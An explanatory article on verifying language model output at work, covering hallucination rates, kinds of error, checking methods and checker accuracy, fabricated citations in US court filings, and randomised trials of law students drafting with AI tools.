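# What workplace staff can verify in language model outputs

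## What checking a model's output involves

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written request. Office workers use them, usually through assistants like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to draft letters, summarise documents, answer customers, analyse figures and write code. Some of the output is wrong, so employers commonly ask staff to review it before anyone acts on it. The main part of that review is verification, which means comparing the output with something independent of it, such as a source, a record, a test or the reviewer's own knowledge, to find out whether it is right. Reading a draft for tone and grammar is useful but doesn't verify it, because false sentences can be well written.

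### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far and the patterns it learnt from a large body of writing, then selects one and adds it to the text. Court decisions have names, years and reference numbers in a familiar format, so when a lawyer asks for a precedent, the model can produce a citation in that format whether or not the case exists. The procedure itself does not check the citation against a register of cases.

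People in the field call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, trace them to flawed training data, a mismatch between what training optimises and what users expect, and how models select words. Connecting a model to a search engine or a set of documents gives it sources beyond its training data, though it can still misread what it retrieves.

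Current models still produce wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the test questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

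The firm's page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is therefore different from the share of all answers that were wrong. For example, a model with a 59% rate that answered 75 of 100 questions correctly would give about 15 wrong answers. Its other 10 responses would be partial answers or refusals.

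Models differ widely in this rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which gets the most questions right, still fails to answer 21% of them correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it then removed the easier questions, so the September and November figures are not comparable. A low rate also doesn't prove knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score zero. The test uses hard factual questions, so the percentages don't carry over to a task like summarising an attached contract, but they do show that a confident answer from a leading model may be a guess.

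### Four kinds of error

A fabrication is a reference, quotation or fact that does not exist, such as an invented court case. Misrepresentation is harder to see because the model cites a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. Reese Wong gives an example in the World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026). In a pilot that connected an AI assistant to Uruguay's public energy data, the assistant attributed a change in the data partly to climate factors. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, the dataset contained no climate data. A worker who confirmed only that the dataset existed would have missed the problem.

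Reasoning can be wrong even when the facts it starts from are all correct. If a model's output includes the sentence "Sales rose 20%, from 200 units to 250," both sales figures may match the records, but the increase is 25%.

An omission is something the output should contain but does not. A summary of a lease could leave out the clause that lets the landlord end it early and still have no false sentence for the checker to find. To notice the omission, the checker has to know what a lease normally contains or read the lease itself.

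### Ways to check

The methods open to an ordinary worker differ in what they require and in which of these errors they can expose.

| Way of checking | What it needs | What it can reveal | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Familiarity with the subject | Claims that contradict known facts; gaps an expert would notice | Plausible claims about anything unfamiliar |
| Source document | Access to the source, and time to read it | Fabrication and misrepresentation; omissions, if the worker reads the whole source | Mistakes in the source itself |
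| Recalculation | The original figures and a sound method | Arithmetic slips and wrong formulas | Wrong input figures |
| Test run | Code or a spreadsheet that runs, and cases with known answers | Failures in the cases tried | Failures in cases nobody tried |
| A colleague | Someone with relevant knowledge and time to spare | Errors the first checker is badly placed to see | Assumptions both people share |
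| A second model | Another model, preferably with the same documents | Disagreements that show where to look | Errors both models make |

Asking a colleague or a second model to check an output may not provide an independent check. A colleague who receives only the draft has little besides memory to compare it with. Two models trained on much the same text may give the same wrong answer, and when they disagree, someone still has to find out which one is right.

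In practice, people check more loosely than the table describes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 members of the US public in May 2025, and 890 gave usable answers to a question about checking. A quarter of the 890 said they compared results with other sources, often through a search engine and sometimes by opening the links in the answer. A few compared answers from several AI tools.

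Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or clashes with what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for a warning sign may not check an output whose only errors are hard to spot. Ryser and colleagues found the same habit in a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by their poor content. This figure covers only the hallucinations people noticed, which would under-represent well-written ones. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

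### Knowing when to stop

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association in November), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues that checking has no clear end. She observes that people generally know when something they are creating is done, or at least good enough for the task. But someone checking a finished briefing doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. If they find nothing in ten minutes, the briefing could be sound, or they could have looked in the wrong places.

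Feigh counts this as a cognitive burden and adds two more. Finding an error adds time, because it starts a new round of correction and rechecking. Checking also reduces motivation, because a checker may spend an hour learning that nothing was wrong, while a writer sees pages accumulate. Feigh compares the work to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. The underlying problem, which the engineer David Woods described in 1985, is that automation takes over practical authority for a piece of work while a person remains responsible for the result.

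The essay is more an argument from older research on automation than a measurement, and Feigh says that the evidence does not establish a universal "tax" on using AI. The essay also contrasts checking with making a little too sharply, since writers often struggle to know when to stop and some checks do finish. A worker can look up all twelve cases cited in a memo, for example, and a recalculation ends at the last row. But the search for errors that nobody has listed in advance, especially omissions, has no natural end. An employer can make the job finite by specifying which comparisons to make, but workers will then miss any errors outside them. Either way, checking each output takes time and effort, and Feigh concludes that workers who stay accountable for AI-assisted work must get the time, training and authority to verify it.

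### Measuring a checker

In a hypothetical batch of 100 outputs, 10 are wrong. A checker reviews them all, catches 6 of the wrong ones, and marks 9 of the 90 correct ones as wrong.

| | Checker accepts | Checker marks as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker marks as wrong, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. A false alarm is a correct output that the checker marks as wrong. There are 9 of these, or 10% of the correct outputs. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, which happened 4 times. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one. If the checker rejects every marked output, all 9 false alarms become cases of underreliance, and someone must redo work that was fine. If the checker rechecks the marked outputs first, some of the 9 may be accepted.

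Of the 85 accepted outputs, 4 are wrong, or 4.7%. Checking has therefore cut the error rate from 10% to a little under half of that. The general formula takes p as the share of outputs that are wrong, d as the detection rate and f as the share of good outputs that the checker marks as wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then:

p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With the numbers above, this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.81), or 0.047.

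An employer who sees only the final 4.7% error rate can't tell how good the checker is, because an unchecked model that was wrong 4.7% of the time would give the same result. Overall accuracy can also mislead. This checker judged 87 of the 100 outputs correctly (accepting 81 correct outputs and catching 6 errors), but a colleague who approved everything unread would have judged 90 correctly.

The share of outputs that are wrong also matters. If the same checker reviews 1,000 outputs from a better model, only 20 of them wrong, and catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, the checker will catch 12 errors, miss 8 and raise 98 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the accepted outputs will be wrong, but almost nine in ten of the checker's objections will be mistaken. The rates may change, however, if Feigh's comparison with airport screening holds for office work.

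### What people say about checking

All these measures require someone to know which outputs were wrong. Surveys lack that information, which matters when two well-known results appear to conflict.

Kelley and colleagues found that 75% of people (669 of the 890 who gave usable answers) check results from generative AI at least sometimes. They asked an open-ended question about whether, why and how people check, and one of the researchers sorted the replies. The 75% includes the 28% who broadly said yes without saying how often. Only 13% said they always check, while 24% said they check rarely or not at all. The respondents were members of the public, many of whom use AI at home, so the result isn't specific to work.

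The 66% of workers reported to rely on AI output without evaluating it include anyone who has done so even once, on a trivial email. The figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Employees answered the question "At your work, how often have you…" for a list of items, including "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Of those who answered, 34% chose "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% something between "sometimes" and "very often". The 66% combines everyone except the "never" group.

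Later accounts often omit this detail. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, stayed close to the question, writing that 66% of employees who use AI at work "have relied" on output without evaluating it. Ryser and colleagues instead described a present habit, writing that 66% of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy". They also referred only to LLMs, although the question was about AI output in general.

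As worded, the two results are compatible, because the same person can check most outputs and still have let some through. Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees how often they verify accuracy before using an output and how often they practise four other careful habits. For each of the five habits, at most 7% answered "never", and on average about half said they practised it most of the time or always. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and also more likely to say they regularly engage critically with AI (53% against 40%).

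Neither question measures how many errors people catch. A worker who honestly reports checking everything may catch six errors in ten, or only one. To measure this, researchers have to know in advance where the errors are, for example by planting mistakes in the outputs (seeded errors), and then count how many people catch. Experimenters have done this with benefits caseworkers and with non-programmers reading data analyses. Self-reports of harm also miss undetected errors. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, but they could report only the mistakes they had found out about.

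## Fabricated citations in court filings

Checking whether a cited court case exists usually takes a minute or two. American lawyers cite decisions in a standard format, such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The citation gives the parties, the volume, series and first page where the decision is published, the page that supports the writer's point, the court and the year. A search for "997 F.2d 762" in a legal database should bring up *Aves v. Shah*. If it brings up a different case, the citation is wrong, and if it brings up nothing, the case may not exist. This is one of the quickest and most conclusive checks on a language model's output, but lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing citations that would fail it.

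The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief (a written legal argument) full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts have since quoted the line to other lawyers.

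### What the public record counts

Princeton University researchers identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and found that the number grew from year to year (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). Part of their data comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains. By October 2026, the database listed 2,203 court matters, of which 1,264 were from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most cases involve people without a lawyer, though Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

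The number of decisions has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". But some of the fall may come from late recording. In the spring, Charlotin told Scientific American, for its article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that decisions had plateaued at 350 to 400 a quarter. The database now lists more than 400 for each of the first two quarters, so the latest figures may also rise as more decisions come to light.

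None of these numbers is a detection rate, because *AI Hallucination Cases* leaves out fabricated citations that lawyers deleted before filing and those that nobody has noticed. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes only matters in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. In those matters, the filer missed the error and somebody else caught it.

For example, lawyers in one city might receive 100 invented citations from AI tools and delete 95 of them. Judges then catch 3 of the remaining 5. In another city, lawyers receive 5 and delete none, and judges also catch 3. The lawyers' detection rate is 95% in the first city and zero in the second, but the public record is the same. So a rising count of caught citations could mean more use of AI, worse checking by filers, or closer reading by judges and opponents.

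### Five ways a citation can be wrong

Liu and colleagues identified five types of error in real filings. One is a non-existent citation, which matches no case, like the "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" that a self-represented plaintiff cited in Nevada. Another is a mismatched case name, where the name and the number belong to different cases. For example, an attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with the number for *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

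A wrong page reference names the right case but gives a page that doesn't support the point, such as page 511 when the passage is on page 514. The researchers constructed that example, and their example from a court is an Ohio lawyer who gave no page numbers. People also cited wrong pages before language models. A brief from 2021 or earlier cites page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when the right page is 68.

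In a misquotation, the quoted words do not appear in the decision. For example, a plaintiff in Colorado misquoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts to punish people who litigate in bad faith. The last type is misrepresented content. A defence attorney in Pennsylvania wrote that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had required plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of defamatory words. The case is real, but the decision does not say this.

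How much work it takes to find each error depends on who is checking. A law clerk checks other people's filings for a judge, while a lawyer can check a draft before filing it. Both often have access to Westlaw or Lexis, the main paid databases. Someone without a subscription can use CourtListener, a free database from the nonprofit Free Law Project.

| Error | Law clerk | Lawyer | Person without a paid database |
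|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Search for the number, then the parties' names in case the number has a typing error | Run the same searches, then delete or replace the citation | Search CourtListener, then the web or a law library if nothing appears |
| Mismatched case name | Open the result and compare name, court and year | Do the same, then find out which case, if either, makes the point | Do the same, unless the number is one that only Westlaw or Lexis uses |
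| Wrong page reference | Turn to the page, then search the rest of the decision | Do the same, or note the page when first reading the case | Read the free copy, which may lack the official page numbers |
| Misquotation | Search the decision for the exact words | Copy the words afresh from the decision | Search the free copy, if there is one |
| Misrepresented content | Read enough of the decision to judge whether it supports the claim | Do the same before building an argument on it | Do the same without legal training |

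Even the simplest search is less decisive without a subscription. Liu and colleagues took 27,949 distinct citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener's lookup failed to find 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of the missing ones were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Suppose a batch of 1,000 citations includes 20 invented ones. A search with the same gap would find none of the 20, but it would also miss 98 of the 980 real ones, so five in six of the missing citations would be real. Checking the missing citations with a commercial provider may cost up to $100 a query. In Canada, where a free national database covers nearly all recent judgments, one tribunal said the check takes only "a simple search".

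A search can find a fake case name in a genuine court decision, because judges name invented cases when they penalise people for citing them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that Lexis was introducing for such decisions, warning of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". The searcher has to open the cited case itself to confirm that it exists.

In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks adds two errors outside the Princeton list. First, a brief may cite a real decision that is no longer good law because a later court set it aside. Lawyers check for this with a citator,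 a service that tracks how later courts treated each case. Second, an AI-written brief may concede a point that the client didn't need to give up, which only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who fixed the easier error in a filing and left the harder one. After learning that the quotations in the filing did not exist, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

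### Why the work can grow as models improve

Liu and colleagues also measured how often models produce bad citations. They worked backwards from filings with known fabrications to write 92 drafting prompts, then gave them to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the number.

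Early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong by this definition. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). All these rates are lower bounds on citation errors because they exclude misquotations and misrepresented content. They may also differ from the rate in ordinary legal drafting because the prompts were based on filings that had gone wrong.

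Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times in other decisions, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise it and a free database is less likely to have it.

The total time needed to check every citation is the number of filings times the citations in each times the minutes per citation, whatever the error rate. A hundred briefs with 10 citations each need 1,000 lookups, and at an error rate of 5% they contain 50 bad citations. If better models cut the rate to 2% but lawyers now file 150 briefs with 20 citations each, there are 3,000 lookups and 60 bad citations. Liu and colleagues predict that filings will multiply in this way because AI makes drafting cheaper, but they did not measure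 such an increase. When filers don't check their citations, the work falls to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges.

The models in the experiment are now at least a year old. Stanford researchers have since tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and the newest almost never invented references, according to a Russian press report by Gubailovsky (2026), *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The result isn't specific to court cases, but it fits Charlotin's explanation for the falling quarterly counts. It also undercuts the Princeton conclusion that the problem will not go away as models improve, at least for invented cases. A lower rate of invention doesn't show whether the real cases a model cites support the lawyer's argument.

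### Why filers skip the check

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early sanctions cases repeatedly told courts they had not known AI could fabricate information, or had thought the tool was something like Westlaw. Others blamed a lack of time, and Liu and colleagues cite three such cases from 2025 and 2026. People facing a penalty have reason to choose a sympathetic explanation, so these statements are weak evidence of what happened. Lack of time is also a more plausible reason for not reading 20 decisions, which could take days, than for not looking up 20 citations, which takes 20 minutes at one minute each.

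Some lawyers continue to cite fabricated cases even after they know about the problem. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after promising to stop, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Courts have raised the penalties because lighter ones failed to deter people. After finding fictitious citations in three filings, a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and imposed costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The State Bar of California has proposed explicitly requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that people who sign filings vouch for their citations and quotations.

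Lawyers may check output less carefully when it comes from professional research software. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir cites a 2025 evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they searched real documents before answering.

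For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which represents people too poor to hire a lawyer, between March 2025 and March 2026. One said that Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, for example, a tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that does not support it. Participants considered misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. All 17 stressed the need for human verification, though one expected colleagues under time pressure to accept outputs without checking them, and another could not afford Westlaw. The interviews recorded opinions and experiences, mostly from people who had not used AI professionally, and did not test whether anyone could spot such errors.

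People without lawyers may check even less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for legal problems. Most did not mention verification, though some of the writers may have checked without saying so. A minority described comparing answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Comparing models is a poor substitute for looking up the case, which people can often do in a free database.

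### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that generative AI often has little net value for lawyers because they have to check its output manually. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) bases this argument on two features of the technology: it can't determine whether its statements are true, and users can't see how it reached them. Lawyers must not mislead a court and are responsible for everything they submit, so any gain in efficiency brings a matching need for verification. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a commentary for the University of Auckland, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

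Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that the paper has no new empirical evidence. It also argues that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of a file, so a poor result in legal research is weak evidence about the other parts. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) matches the amount of checking to the stakes, with light checking for minor tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. But some high-stakes errors are quick to catch. An invented case takes a minute to detect, even though filing one can end a lawyer's role in a lawsuit.

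Checking citations can cancel out the time AI saves, depending on how thorough the check is and where the saving came from. Suppose AI saves a lawyer three hours on a draft with 20 citations. Looking up every citation takes 20 minutes, which leaves most of the saving intact. Reading the relevant part of each decision, at 10 minutes apiece, takes another 200 minutes and eliminates it. But a careful lawyer working without AI would have read those decisions anyway. If the three hours came only from faster searching and writing, the only extra work is the time spent on cases that turn out to be fake or irrelevant. If they came from not reading the cases, AI saved no time, because the lawyer still has to read them. Randomised trials with law students offer better evidence on time than either side of this debate has produced.

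Lawyers could also check less if they knew where a tool tends to fail. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. However, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that most lawyers have no such evidence for their own tasks, and that a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. They must then check everything or accept a risk of unknown size. It is practical to confirm that every cited case exists, but often impractical to check what all of them say.

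The public defenders saw the most promise outside legal research, in reviewing evidence such as police reports, audio recordings and body-camera video. They most often wanted transcripts and summaries, and eight of the 17 were interested in AI that finds key moments in video. One said that software had saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward. Checking that a flagged minute contains the event takes about a minute, but confirming that nothing important happens elsewhere requires watching the rest of the video, which some defenders said they would still do.

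## Law students drafting with AI assistance

Court records include only the errors that someone caught after filing. Researchers who set tasks for law students can find more, because they collect all the finished work and can check it for mistakes. If a student's memo still contains a false statement, the student either missed it or never looked for it.

### Hallucinations left in finished work

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two AI tools in a randomised trial with 127 upper-level students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. The six assignments resembled a junior lawyer's work and included a client email, a non-disclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that each student did two assignments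 without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The researchers randomised which tool went with which assignment.

Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the students used two 2024 tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI, in October of that year. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which worked through intermediate steps before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, retrieves court decisions and other legal sources, writes its answer from them and lets the user compare the answer with the sources.

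The finished work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI, 4 with no AI and 11 with o1-preview, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a vLex press release. Each condition covered about 250 pieces of work, so the rates were roughly one hallucination per 85, 64 and 23 pieces, respectively.

vLex advertised the result as fewer hallucinations than humans produce, but a gap of one is no evidence of a difference. Even the gap between 4 and 11 is less firm than it looks. If 15 hallucinations fell at random between two equally careful groups, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 12% of the time.

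Retrieval could have kept the number of hallucinations low in two ways. A model given the text of real decisions is less likely to make up a case or a holding, and students can check a statement more easily when they can open its source without searching for it. The errors that remained may have been little more than the mistakes students make anyway when they read and summarise cases. The four hallucinations in the work done without AI suggest how common those mistakes are.

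The counts can't separate the two effects because they come from finished work, not from the tools' first output. Like the public record of court filings, they don't show what share of errors people caught. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that commercial retrieval tools still hallucinated in tests, so retrieval tools of the period probably gave students some errors to catch.

The trial offers evidence on whether checking cancels the time saved, a question that Yuvaraj and the critics of the verification-value paradox argued about without measurements. On five of the six assignments, students finished 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). These times include any checking the students chose to do. Students using Vincent AI saved time and left no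 more hallucinations than they did when working without AI, so the paradox doesn't hold in its strong form for these assignments. Students using o1-preview may have saved some of their time by skipping checks.

The graders nevertheless preferred the work done with o1-preview. It improved overall quality by about 10% to 28% on four assignments, compared with 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. It also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools. Students with either tool wrote more smoothly and made fewer typing errors, so a supervisor who treats sloppy prose as a sign of careless research would have seen fewer warning signs.

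### Using AI at the start and at the end

Lawyers have to use their own understanding of the law to judge whether a decision supports an argument, because no database search can settle that. People may understand less if AI did the reading. Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, tested this concern in a randomised trial published in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year students took part in autumn 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model.

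All the students did four tasks on restrictions that stay with an object when its owner resells it, a subject the researchers expected to be unfamiliar. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the time limits, and the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports the comprehension scores.

| Task | Time limit | Who had AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: read five sources and write a memo stating the rule | 75 minutes | Half the students | Memos written with AI were 50% to 70% better |
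| Comprehension: answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody | No real difference (averages of 3.86 and 3.88 correct) |
| Application: write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | Students who had used AI for the synthesis did better |
| Revision: improve the application memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse |

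For the synthesis, the AI group uploaded the sources and asked Gemini to state the rule. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the researchers then told the group to read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions. The packet was 12 pages long, so a complete check was feasible.

The AI group's work contained no more hallucinations than the other group's, which Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas takes as a sign that verification works when people do it. That may be right, but every student in the AI group was told to check, so there are no AI users without that instruction to compare them with. A model is also less likely to invent sources when the user has supplied them all.

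Early AI use improved the later application memo, although the researchers had predicted it would hurt. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for the quality of each student's synthesis. Schwarcz concludes that AI gave students a better grasp of the rules, which they kept when they no longer had the tool.

Another explanation, which fits at least as well, is that the AI group had better notes to work from, because students could consult their own synthesis memos while writing the application memo. Both groups scored the same on the closed-book questions, which they had to answer from memory. With only six questions, the test could have missed a small difference, but the scores are not evidence that AI users understood more, or that they understood less, as was originally feared.

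A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the group without AI to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the researchers had tested the limit beforehand and that this group used 69 minutes on average. That average suggests that many students used nearly all their time, so haste may explain some of AI's advantage. Schwarcz agrees that some participants would have done better with more time, but defends the limit as typical of legal practice.

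### Judging changes to one's own good work

Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that at the revision stage, the weakest memos gained nearly two points and the strongest lost up to eight. The students had a financial incentive to do well and could have submitted their original text, so those who submitted a worse version of a strong memo presumably did not realise it was worse.

The size of the decline is uncertain because no group revised without AI. Very high scores usually reflect some luck in grading, so regrading unchanged memos would tend to lower the top scores and raise the bottom ones. This effect could explain some of the pattern.

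Schwarcz offers another reason and calls it speculation. The students were near the end of three hours of demanding work and had 20 minutes left. An AI revision can blur the meaning of a text, and writers easily overlook this in their own work because they already know what they meant.

For example, a student might have written that "a seller may be able to enforce the restriction against a buyer who knew of it". A revision could turn this into "sellers can enforce such restrictions against later buyers". The new sentence is shorter and more confident, but it drops the qualifier "may be able to" and the condition that the buyer knew of the restriction. It contains no invented case to look up, and a tired student who reads only the new version may mentally supply what is missing. To catch the change, the student has to compare the two sentences and check whether they make the same legal claim.

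AI suggestions can help weak writers and hurt strong ones even when both are equally good at spotting harmful changes. If a model proposes 20 changes to each of two memos, and each change raises or lowers the memo's score by one point, 13 changes might help the weak memo and 7 harm it, while 7 help the strong memo and 13 harm it. Two students who accept everything both catch none of the harmful changes, but the weak memo gains six points and the strong memo loses six. Accepting every suggestion does more harm as the original draft gets better, because fewer passages need fixing and more can be made worse.

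Earlier research suggests that the revision task itself contributed to the decline. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found in a law exam experiment that the benefit of GPT-4 depended heavily on a student's starting skill. In the American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz says that GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt others in earlier research, but that o1-preview and Vincent AI later helped strong students too. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after both tools, so a less capable model is unlikely to explain why the decline reappeared.

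University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026) reports that the researchers advise lawyers to use AI mainly for work whose output they can "independently assess, explain, and build on", and to avoid it when they are exhausted or under severe time pressure. However, the strong students were reasonably well placed to assess a revision of their own memo, and the trial did not test the explanation behind the advice about fatigue.

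### Trained students who still submitted errors

Students at the University of Wollongong in Australia had more preparation and far more time. In an elective on law and emerging technologies, Armin Alimardani asked them to write a policy submission to government on self-driving vehicles. They could use AI if they supported its content with credible sources and described how they had used it. Before the assignment, they practised writing prompts, recognising the tools' limits and verifying output, and received feedback. Alimardani published the results in February 2025, so the students used models from 2024 or earlier.

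Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 let Alimardani study their assignments. Some of the 28 had submitted false material from AI, but Alimardani's summaries do not give the number. The abstract of *Borderline disaster* (2025) refers to "a notable portion of students", and Alimardani's own article in the Law Society Journal, *The Siren's Song of GenAI*, refers to "several". Even a percentage would be hard to generalise from 28 volunteers, since students who knew they had been careless had a reason to decline.

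Students rarely cited wholly invented sources. More often, they cited a real source for something it did not say, a form of misrepresentation that also troubles courts. One student wrote that self-driving vehicles could take "up to 9 out of 10 cars" off city streets. In the source, that figure was for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another wrote that Caterpillar's self-driving trucks had moved more than 5 billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the tonnage but did not give that period.

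In both cases, a student who searched the source for "9 out of" or "5 billion" would have found the number and might have stopped checking. The errors were in the conditions attached to the numbers, which the student could find only by reading the full sentence or passage.

Alimardani also missed some of these errors at first when marking. Alimardani found them only after spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source, and doubts that many would have surfaced without the study. A partner who reviews a junior's memo in half an hour is in much the same position as Alimardani was on the first reading. Alimardani adds that, for some tasks, using AI and then verifying everything may take longer than traditional research. Verification should take an author less time than it took Alimardani, though, because the author should already have read the sources.

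The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of the misrepresentations AI caused. The Minnesota and Michigan students' unaided work contained four hallucinations, which suggests that people also misreport sources without AI.

### Verification drift

Alimardani coined the term "verification drift" for one possible explanation of the errors. In verification drift, users start out cautious because they know AI output can be wrong, but they gradually become overconfident in it as they work and see less need to verify it. The output's authoritative tone may contribute, as may the many correct details around the false ones.

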